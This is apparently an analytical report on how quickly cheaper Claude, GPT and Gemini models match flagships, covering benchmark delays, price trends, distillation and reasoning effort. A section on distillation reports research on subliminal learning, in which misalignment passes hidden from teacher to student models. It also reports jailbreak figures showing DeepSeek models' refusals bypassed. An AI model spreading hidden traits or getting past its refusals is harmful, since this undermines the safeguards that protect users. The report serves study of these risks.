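Opus 5.5 is the clearest case of catching up. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says it matches Fable 5.1 on most work, and the published scores suggest it was better. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) reports that it led by more than ten points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also leads on AutomationBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, if we compare Anthropic's scores for Opus 5.5 with OpenAI's for Fable 5.1. That comparison looks fair, because the two companies' scores for the older Opus 5 agree to within about a point on the two tests where they can be compared.

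Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 six days later, at half the price of Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports a score of 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 10.3% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for complex work that needs careful judgement, so a higher score on one coding test doesn't show that Sonnet 5.5 matches Opus 5.5 overall.

The cheapest tier remained well behind. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model*, reports that Haiku 5.5 scored 39.2% on the same test, a little over half of Sonnet 5.5's score. Haiku 5.5 costs a hundredth as much as Fable 5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. It came out 120 days after Fable 5 and still scored about five points below that model's 44.5%.

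OpenAI needed two attempts to come close to its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol was less capable than Astra. It scored only one point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the AA index, at half the price. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced it a week later and cut the gap to Astra from five points to one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that the model "nearly matches" Astra on coding, computer use and professional work.

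By then OpenAI had a stronger flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it wasn't selling. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, notes that the company had declined a day earlier to release it because of safety concerns. The new Sol had nearly caught the best model on sale but was further behind the best one OpenAI had built.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash are the only Google pair with a clear order of release. The later Flash models had no new Pro model to match, so only their backward delay is meaningful.

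### When a tie shows little

Some ties in the companies' tables would have appeared even if no model had caught up, because some tests barely separate the models. According to Wheatley, GPT-6.1 Sol equalled Astra on DeepSWE 1.1, a software engineering test. But in OpenAI's table for Astra's launch, the older GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 72.7% on that test, Google's cheap Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% and Astra scored 74.1%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 separates the same models much better, with 57.9% for Astra, 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On GPQA Diamond, all six models in the table score between 92.6% and 96.0%, so that test is almost useless for judging parity between them.

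AutomationBench gives better evidence that GPT-6.1 Sol caught up. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% and Astra scored 41.4%. Wheatley reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored just below Astra but above Opus 5.5, which scored about 40%. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore closed nearly all of the 23-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

The next model down may already match a flagship on some tests when the flagship comes out, so its score that day is worth checking. R&D World (2026) compares Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, using figures from Anthropic's system cards. Opus 4.8 was 1.6 points behind on both OSWorld-Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, but 6.4 behind on SWE-bench Verified and 10.8 behind on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. If a score within two points counts as a match, the catch-up delay on the first two tests is zero days, because Opus 4.8 was already on sale at half the price.

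An index can also change between two releases. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same score, 61. At the end of the month, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.1 Sol was five points above GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below Astra, so Astra now led GPT-5.6 Sol by six points. Presumably the firm had changed the tests in its index. By the first scores, a model at two-fifths of Astra's price matched it on the day Astra launched, whereas by the second, no cheaper OpenAI model came within a point of it for 26 days. The scores used to measure a delay should therefore all come from the same version of an index.

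### Fable 5 and Opus 5 in full

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and Opus 5 followed on 24 July at half the price. OpenAI's table lists scores for both on sixteen individual tests of ability. OpenAI chose the tests to present its own model, but it has no obvious reason to favor one Claude model over the other. Each score is the model's best at any effort setting, so the comparison ignores the cost of the answers. Ten of the sixteen tests show the range of results.

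| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutomationBench | 17.4 | 26.9 | +9.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 44.5 | 52.6 | +8.1 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 69.9 | 73.7 | +3.8 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 87.4 | 90.8 | +3.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.6 | 93.7 | +1.1 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (programming) | 53.5 | 53.4 | −0.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 63.8 | 63.6 | −0.2 |
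| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 60.9 | 56.4 | −4.5 |
| ExploitGym (hacking) | 28.4 | 22.0 | −6.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 | 73.2 | −14.6 |

How many of the sixteen tests Opus 5 passes depends on the margin.

| Margin in percentage points | Tests on which Opus 5 matched Fable 5 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 of 16 |
| 1 | 12 of 16 |
| 2 | 13 of 16 |
| 5 | 14 of 16 |
| 7 | 15 of 16 |
| 15 | 16 of 16 |

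The delay is 45 days at any margin if parity means matching the flagship on most tests, but longer if it means coming within five points on every test, which Opus 5 did not do. It fell short mainly in mathematics, where the evidence is weak. The two mathematics scores are consistent with a test of 41 problems, of which Fable 5 solved 36 and Opus 5 solved 30. With so few problems, the standard error of the difference would be about nine points, so chance could account for much of the gap.

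The overall verdicts conflict as well. Opus 5 scores one point higher than Fable 5 on the AA index, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it first among all models in July. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, still preferred Fable 5 for daily use and advised readers not to pay too much attention to the benchmarks. A possible reason, thezvi speculates, is that Anthropic trained Opus 5 mainly for bounded tasks, the kind most benchmarks contain. The Decoder adds that Opus 5 often answers when it is unsure, which raised its hallucination rate to 50%. These objections don't invalidate the scores, but they are a reason to call the two models comparable rather than to say that Opus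 5 replaced Fable 5.

For hacking, the delay was 105 days, compared with 45 days on general tests. The right comparison here is the less restricted Mythos 5, and the ExploitGym score in the Fable 5 column is presumably from that version. The first cheaper model to match Mythos 5 was Opus 5.5. Anthropic's system card for the September flagship states that Mythos 5.1 equals or beats Mythos 5 across the company's hacking tests and substantially outperforms Opus 5 on nearly all of those in the card. Opus 5.5, released 21 days after Mythos 5.1, equalled or beat it on every hacking test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

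The starting date matters too. Counted from 1 July, when Fable 5 went back on sale, the delay to Opus 5 is 23 days.

### Whether the delays are shrinking

The delays seem to shrink, from 108 days in 2024 to 6 days in September 2026. A simple test is to compare each flagship with every later one and count how often the later one had the shorter delay. With no trend, this should happen about half the time. The count uses the first close or matching model for each of eleven flagships, so it omits Haiku 5.5 and does not include GPT-6 Sol as a match for Astra.

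| Flagships included | Comparisons in which the later one had the shorter delay | Chance of a decline at least this strong in random order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eleven | 38 of 55 | 6% |
| Without Claude 3 Opus | 28 of 45 | 19% |
| Without Claude 3 Opus and Opus 5.5 | 19 of 36 | 46% |

The apparent decline depends on the flagships at the two ends of the series, Claude 3 Opus and Opus 5.5. Claude 3 Opus is the only flagship in the series from before November 2025, and one pair can't represent all of 2024. Opus 5.5 counts as a flagship only because it outscored Fable 5.1, which remained the most expensive Claude model. Without those two, the later delay is shorter in 19 comparisons and longer in 17, so there is no trend. Even these figures are biased toward showing a decline, because they leave out flagships that have not yet been matched.

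Another problem is that the eleven delays mix matches with near-matches. Only four are matches, with delays of 108, 45, 88 and 21 days. In the other seven, the cheaper model only came close, and some of these models may have needed weeks more, or another version, to reach parity. Two of the delays come from Sonnet 4.6, whose "close" verdicts are based only on coding and computer use.

Anthropic's new top tier makes the series even harder to interpret. Fable 5 was nominally the flagship when Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June, and Sonnet 5 was well short of it. But Fable 5 was off sale until the next day, so Opus 4.8 was the best Claude model that most customers could buy when Sonnet 5 launched. Sonnet 5 came close to Opus 4.8 on general work, and Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 could match it on some tasks at high effort. However, on a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, Sonnet 5 never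 produced a full working exploit and did much worse than Opus 4.8.

Comparing models by product name avoids the change of tier, but the delays still show no trend. The first Sonnet model to come close to or pass each Opus model was released 108, 85, 12, 33, 66 and 6 days after it. The 66-day delay is between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, which beat Opus 5 by 18 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

The delays rise and fall depending on when an Opus model launches in the Sonnet release cycle. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 came out at intervals of 133 and 90 days. The next Sonnet catches up with an Opus model within days if the Opus launched just before it, but takes most of a cycle if the Opus launched just after the previous Sonnet. Sonnet 4.6 came close to one Opus model after 85 days and to its successor after 12. If Opus launches fell at random within such a cycle, the average delay would be half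 the interval, or 45 to 67 days. A delay of six days may therefore reflect the launch calendar more than how fast cheap models improve.

### Checking the delays against prices

Catch-up can also be measured as a fall in price. If a cheaper model equals the flagship, the same performance now costs less. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), estimates how fast this happens across the whole industry. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which gives the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted this equation:

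log(cost of running the benchmark) = b₀ + b₁ × log(performance) + b₂ × time

The fit measures performance as the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), where p is the score. The coefficient b₂ gives the change in cost over time at constant performance. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The evidence is strongest for GPQA Diamond, with 138 price points from 93 models, and weakest for SWE-bench Verified, with 19 models.

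This rate can be turned into an expected delay:

expected days = 365 × log(price ratio) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The price ratio is the flagship's price divided by the cheaper model's. For the two Claude pairs, these are list prices. For the GPT pair, they are the average costs per task in Artificial Analysis's index, $3.26 for Astra and $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which are closer than list prices to what the study measured. Expected days are rounded to the nearest ten.

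| Pair | Price ratio | Expected days at 10 times a year | Expected days at 5 times a year | Actual days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 to Opus 5 | 2 | 110 | 160 | 45 |
| Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 | 2.5 | 150 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.5 | 240 | 340 | 26 |

The actual delays are one-ninth to one-half as long as the faster rate implies. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell faster at higher levels of performance, by a factor of 31 a year for the best scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7 a year for the lowest. Even at the rate of 31, the expected delays would be about 70, 100 and 160 days.

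The last row is not a credible measure of technical progress, because a price that falls by a factor of 4.5 every 26 days would fall more than a billionfold in a year. More likely, the flagship's launch price was well above the lowest price at which the company could soon offer the same performance, and the cheaper model was already in development. Riley reports that OpenAI built GPT-6 Sol with much the same training methods as Astra and then tuned it for cost. In that case, the time between the two launches mostly reflects the company's schedule and prices.

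The study can't show whether cheaper models are catching up faster, since it fits a single constant rate and ends before most of the pairs in this section begin. It helps explain why there is so much room for cheaper models below the flagship. While a given level of performance got cheaper, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning. A company that adds a more expensive top tier can soon sell a cheaper model that performs nearly as well, without any change in the underlying trend.

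### A range for the next flagship

The ten delays since November 2025 range from 6 to 88 days, with a median of 31. If the next delay comes from the same distribution, it has a 9 in 11 (82%) chance of falling within that range. A reasonable forecast is therefore that the first cheaper model to come close to the next flagship will arrive one week to three months after it, with a central estimate of about one month.

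The range should be somewhat wider. The ten delays aren't independent, and they leave out flagships that no cheaper model had yet approached, so the upper end should be nearer four months. The lower end could be zero, because OpenAI launched a flagship and a mid-tier model together in November 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Whether the mid-tier model counts as a match depends on the test and the margin.

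Forecasts for stricter questions need a later range. For hacking, only two delays between Anthropic models are usable, 21 and 105 days, so a forecast can't be much more precise than about three weeks to four months. The time since the last mid-tier release is more useful for forecasting here than any trend line. If a company last updated its mid-tier model three months ago, the next one is probably close, and a flagship launched now may have a cheaper rival within weeks. Three of the ten delays since November 2025 were 21 days or less, so anyone planning tests should allow for roughly a 30% chance of having no more than three weeks between the flagship and the mid-tier model.

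## How much of the catch-up comes from training: distillation and newer methods

Distillation could explain much of how quickly mid-tier models catch up. In published experiments, training a small model on a larger one's outputs or output probabilities gave it much of the larger model's skill at a fraction of the usual training cost. Google has described using the method for its Flash models. It is harder to establish how much distillation contributes to the short delays among Claude and GPT models, because a model trained a few months later also gets newer data, better training methods and a more efficient design, and companies rarely publish enough to separate these causes.

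### What a teacher's probabilities add

Researchers at Google developed distillation for image recognition. In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Google's chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean, recalls that his team had 300 million images and trained perhaps 50 specialist models on them, such as one for mammals and another for indoor scenes. The specialists did very well as a group, but running all of them for every picture was impractical. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Dean published a solution in 2015, which was to train a single model, the student, to imitate the combined output of the group, the teacher. Today the teacher is usually one large language model and the student is a smaller one.

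A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of word i = e^(zᵢ/τ) ÷ sum of e^(zⱼ/τ) over all words j

Here z is the logit and τ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three words and has to complete the sentence "She poured the milk into the …". The table gives the probabilities from a teacher and two possible students.

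| Word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| glass | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| bowl | 28% | 28% | 2% |
| piano | 2% | 2% | 28% |

Ordinary training uses the word that actually came next in some text, here "glass". The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave that word. For both students this is −ln 0.70 = 0.36, although Student B thinks a piano is a likelier place for milk than a bowl. Distillation compares all the probabilities. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

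distillation loss = τ² × sum over words of p(teacher) × ln[p(teacher) ÷ p(student)]

At a temperature of 1, Student A's loss is zero. Student B's is 0.28 × ln(0.28/0.02) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.28) = 0.69, and reducing it means raising the probability of "bowl" and lowering that of "piano". A higher temperature gives more weight to the unlikely words. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 56%, 35% and 9%, and Student B's loss rises to 1.36.

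Ordinary training can teach a model the same probabilities, but more slowly. If people write "bowl" in 28% of such sentences, a model that reads enough of them will learn that figure, whereas the teacher supplies it in one example. But the teacher's probabilities take up a lot of space, because a real model has a very large vocabulary. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes storing the probabilities of only a limited number of words, k, at each position. This still multiplies the storage by k, but Google found the gain in quality worth the extra storage.

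### From copied text to scored drafts

A developer who can see only the teacher's text can train on that instead. If the teacher completes the milk sentence 100 times, about 70 of its answers will be "glass" and 28 "bowl", so the samples contain the same information with some noise.

DeepSeek used this method for the small models it released with R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company generated 800,000 samples with R1 and trained six open-weight models on them, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The company also trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, using only reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. The last column below shows how far distillation closed the gap between the model trained only with reinforcement learning and R1.

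| Test | 32B model, reinforcement learning only | 32B model, distilled from R1 | R1 | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 66% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 43% |

Smaller students did worse, with the 7-billion-parameter one scoring 55.5 on AIME and the 1.5-billion one 28.9. Even the 32-billion student is a poor example of a cheap model matching an expensive one, because it needs nearly as much computation per token as its teacher. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

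Another weakness of copying text is that the student practises only in situations the teacher gets into. Once it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it faces a situation it hasn't practised, and its errors can accumulate over a long answer. *On-Policy Distillation*, a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

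In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each word as ln[p(teacher) ÷ p(student)]. When Student B writes "piano", the score is ln(0.02/0.28) = −2.64. The score is +2.64 for "bowl" and 0 for "glass". The average score, weighted by how often Student B writes each word, is −0.69. Dropping the minus sign gives the reverse KL divergence, which swaps teacher and student in the formula. It equals the earlier loss only because the example's numbers are symmetrical.

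Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole answer, so a student model that fails gets no information about where it went wrong. Scores from a teacher model for every word can help locate the mistake. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a small model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher gives low scores to the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from them.

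On-policy distillation can take much less computation than other training methods. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, compares it with reinforcement learning on the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on teachers' text and scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 and took 1,800. Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 60% to 70%. It estimated that reaching 70% by training on more of a teacher's text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether one counts the computation used to generate that text.

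These figures exclude the resources used to create the teacher, which is the right way to count for a company that already has a flagship. In the Qwen comparison, distillation raised the final score by about seven points and cut GPU time by 90%. The time saved matters more for the catch-up delay than the higher score does.

### When a student can equal its teacher

Distillation is easiest when the student is the same size as its teacher. Thinking Machines trained a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used that copy to teach the original. The original reached the copy's AIME score in fewer than ten steps. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for good strategies, while the student only has to learn the one that worked.

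*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful evidence for models of different sizes. The researchers trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured how well each model predicted ordinary text. A better teacher helped only up to a point, after which the student got worse because it could no longer imitate the teacher well. This effect is known as the capacity gap. In some runs the student outperformed its teacher, but with enough data and computation, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation.

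They also worked out when distillation saves computation. For each token of training text, the approximate cost is:

cost = 3 × F(student) + F(teacher)

Training a model on one token takes about three times as much compute as running it on one. If the teacher takes five times as much compute to run as the student, distillation takes 8 units per token and ordinary training takes 3, where one unit is the compute needed to run the student on one token. The student therefore has to learn far more from each token for distillation to be worthwhile. Busbridge and colleagues found that it can, provided the company doesn't have to train a teacher just for one student. A company that sells a flagship already has a teacher, and it can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them to train several cheaper models.

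These models were tiny by commercial standards, and the experiments covered only pretraining. For larger models, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that distillation may reduce the computation needed several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy. In one of its examples, human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of factual recall, and the essay's author would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

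A student is therefore most likely to equal its teacher when it is not much smaller and the skill depends on a way of working rather than on stored facts. Many mid-tier models may be in that position. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra cost 2 to 4.5 times as much to use as the cheaper models that matched or nearly matched them. Price is only a rough guide to size, but a several-fold saving would be enough to cover these differences.

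### What companies disclose

Google has described its use of distillation most clearly. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the company distills models of "Flash size and below", as it did in the Gemini 1.5 series. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes the same method for the smaller models in Google's open-weight family. Dean told Latent Space that distillation can bring a small model "very close to your largest model performance", and that for several generations the new Flash had matched or beaten the previous Pro.

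Dean also said that a company must have a frontier model before it can distill one, but that some of Google's models are internal and not necessarily meant for release. The teacher may therefore be a model that is never released, or one released after its student. In either case, the flagship's release date does not show when the student's training could begin.

Google's model cards are vaguer about the newer Flash models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* describes the model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", which could mean distillation, further training of the same parameters or just a shared design. The next two cards don't name a Pro model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* describes 3.5 Flash as based on Gemini 3 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes 3.6 Flash as based on 3.5 Flash.

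Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data. This doesn't establish that Sonnet 5 was distilled from a flagship, because the other models could have been small, or could have written practice questions or reworded documents rather than supplied answers to imitate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that frontier labs "routinely distill their own models" to make cheaper versions. Anthropic presumably counts itself among those labs, so it likely distills some Claude models from others, but the statement doesn't specify which ones.

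The evidence about OpenAI is also indirect. Epoch AI treats the mini models as distilled versions of larger ones but cites no statement from OpenAI. Alibaba discloses more. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's small models train first on text from teacher models, then on text they generate themselves, learning to match the teacher's probabilities.

### Other reasons why a later model is better

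A model can improve a great deal without a stronger teacher model. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1-Zero from the same base model, using only reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. On AIME 2024, V3 scored 39.2 and R1-Zero scored 77.9. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 GPUs. A developer that improves its reinforcement learning could therefore improve a mid-tier model in a few weeks by as much as a good teacher would, not counting the time needed to develop the method.

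Reinforcement learning works less well for small models. In DeepSeek's early experiments, using it alone brought no meaningful gain on AIME in models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. It is therefore a more plausible explanation for catch-up in the upper tiers than for gains in the cheapest tier.

Efficient designs also help. The Gemini 2.5 models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so Google can make a model larger without raising the cost of each answer proportionally. A later model can also learn from newer text, including discussions of tasks and software that did not exist when the flagship was trained.

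Methods spread as well as data. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which one lab makes an advance and the others work out how it did so. Within a company, the team building the mid-tier model can use the flagship's methods immediately. OpenAI, for example, reportedly trained GPT-6 Sol in much the same way as Astra. Some of the apparent catch-up may also come from tuning models to the tests, which Cloutier and colleagues say is easy to do by training on close imitations of public benchmark tasks.

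Google's summer releases show how hard it is to choose between these explanations. According to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the model has an ECI of 155, two points above Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six months earlier. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google credited AI agents with speeding up the development of Gemini 3.8 Flash by repeatedly evaluating and refining the underlying models. But the unreleased Gemini 3.5 Pro could also have served as a teacher, and both explanations could be true.

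### Telling the causes apart

The cleanest test would be to train the same mid-tier model twice with the same data and amount of computation, once with the flagship as its teacher and once without. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's experiments come close, but only for small open-weight models. A company could also publish the teacher's name, the share of the training text that came from it, and the model's scores before and after each stage of training. Those scores would show which stages produced the gain, even without a second training run.

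Outsiders have to rely on weaker clues. If a mid-tier model can describe events that happened after the flagship's training data ends, it must have been trained on newer data, though it may also have been distilled from a larger model. If both models make the same unusual mistakes, the mid-tier model may have learned them from the flagship, but models trained on similar text can also share mistakes. Companies seldom publish their models' sizes, so it is hard to tell whether a low price reflects a smaller model, a more efficient design or a smaller profit margin.

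A mid-tier model beating its flagship also doesn't show how much of the catch-up came from distillation. Sonnet 5.5 outscored Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so imitation of Opus 5.5 is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But some of Busbridge and colleagues' student models also beat their teachers, and Anthropic may have added reinforcement learning after distillation or used a stronger teacher. Distillation can also go from a weaker model to a stronger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that compares a weaker teacher before and after reinforcement learning and uses the difference to train a stronger student.

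Any percentage given for distillation's share of the catch-up in Claude and GPT models would be a guess. The experiments show that this share could be large, but also that better reinforcement learning can produce gains of a similar size.

### What else passes from teacher to student

A student can also pick up its teacher's habits. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), developers of AI training software report that in one experiment, a student learned to keep its reasoning brief from a teacher that did so. The student's performance held up even though it received no reward for correct answers.

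Some traits pass in ways much harder to see. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, which they call subliminal learning, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their experiment. They gave the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and collected its answers to questions that had nothing to do with cats. When they trained a student on those answers and asked it about animals, it showed the same preference. Misalignment can pass in the same way, even after researchers remove every reference to it from the data, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks. Rewording the teacher's text doesn't reliably stop the transfer either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits survived faithful paraphrases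 and even passed through text that contradicted them.

The effect depends heavily on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. Researchers have not observed it when the two come from different original models, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). The usual explanation is that when both models begin with the same parameters, a small training step towards any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more specific account, in which the instruction to the teacher acts like a fixed push on its internal activity and the student learns to reproduce that push. When the researchers removed the push but kept the instruction, the trait largely stopped passing to the student.

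DeepSeek built its student models from Qwen and Llama models, so hidden transfer from R1 is unlikely. It is a more realistic concern between models from the same company. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that developers often get better results if they derive the student's starting parameters from the teacher. Google's description of Gemini 3 Flash as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" could mean this, which could make hidden transfer possible, but the wording is too vague to tell.

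Good behavior is less certain to pass to the student model. Anthropic argues that models made by copying Claude without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards, though it describes no experiment. One reason is that the classifiers around Fable 5 are separate systems, so a student that imitates the model's answers does not acquire them. The student can learn to refuse only if its training data contain refusals, and a developer who wants to pass on a skill has little reason to include them.

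Later training can also erase a model's existing behavior. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on its own company documents, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 45%. With some ordinary chat mixed into the training data, the score was 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, then restored it to 83%. DeepSeek's safety tests covered refusals, which this test did not. Without an external filter, V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of the questions and R1 to 25.2%. When testers added instructions designed to bypass refusals, the figures rose to 36.4% for V3 and 85.9% for R1. The two models share a base, so the difference must come from their later training.

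Anthropic found Sonnet 5 better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but less well aligned than the larger recent Opus and Mythos models. If Sonnet 5 did learn from one of those larger models, it did not acquire all of that model's good behavior.

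## How much of the catch-up comes from reasoning effort at run time

A model can also score higher without new training if it does more reasoning for each answer. On one test of computer use, extra reasoning explains at most about half of the improvement from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5. It probably explains very little of how GPT-6.1 Sol caught up with GPT-6 Astra. Reasoning effort has a bigger effect on safety tests, because a model that looks harmless at a low effort setting may be much more capable at a high one.

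### More work in a single attempt

A language model writes one token at a time and processes all the text so far before each new one, as Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains. Every extra token therefore adds another round of computation. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can solve a problem in steps, keep intermediate results and correct its mistakes. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can also open another file, run a program or check its work.

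In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle at each of its five reasoning effort settings. The drawing took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents at the lowest setting, while at the highest it took more than five minutes and cost 3.4 cents, about 36 times as much. Every setting above the lowest produced a good bicycle frame.

More reasoning effort helps only if the task needs it. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) gave a mid-tier model two tasks: finding eight faults planted in code and solving ten mathematics problems. The model did each task three times at each of three effort levels (low, medium and high). It got full marks in all eighteen runs, and high effort only made it slower. Saxton notes that the tasks were small and that published benchmarks do show gains on long, hard ones.

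More reasoning effort can lower a score. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 did worse at its highest setting on two coding benchmarks. Cheng-Yuan Lee, who develops a similar test called FrontierCode, said this was to be expected on FrontierCode because it also checks that a model changes no more code than necessary, and Opus 5 tends to rewrite the code around the fault at high effort. In a correction to the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic said that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than at the maximum.

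### Several attempts at once

Another way to use more computation is to let the model try a task several times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The user still has to find a correct attempt. If a checker accepts every correct attempt but also 20% of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first attempt it accepts, the chance that this attempt is correct is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or 36%. More attempts can't raise the success rate above that.

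| Attempts | Success if the user can recognise a correct attempt | Success with the imperfect checker | Success if the user picks at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 34% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 36% | 10% |

A program can often check an attempt, for instance by running finished code against a set of tests. For a question with a short answer, the user can take the most common answer across attempts, which works if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. Neither method works well for an essay or a business plan.

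### The controls

Anthropic's current models have five effort levels. The table combines the descriptions in Anthropic's *Effort* and *Steering thinking*. "Thinking" means the reasoning a model writes before and between its actions.

| Level | Thinking | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| low | As little as possible, and none on simple tasks | Simple tasks that need speed and low cost |
| medium | Moderate, and sometimes none on simple questions | Agent tasks that balance speed, cost and quality |
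| high | Almost always, and deep on complex tasks | Complex reasoning and difficult coding |
| xhigh | Always, with extended exploration | Coding and agent tasks of more than 30 minutes |
| max | Always, with no limit on depth | Tasks that need the deepest reasoning |

The effort level affects tool calls and the final answer as well as the thinking. Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so two tasks at the same level can use very different numbers of tokens. In long agent tasks at low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early.

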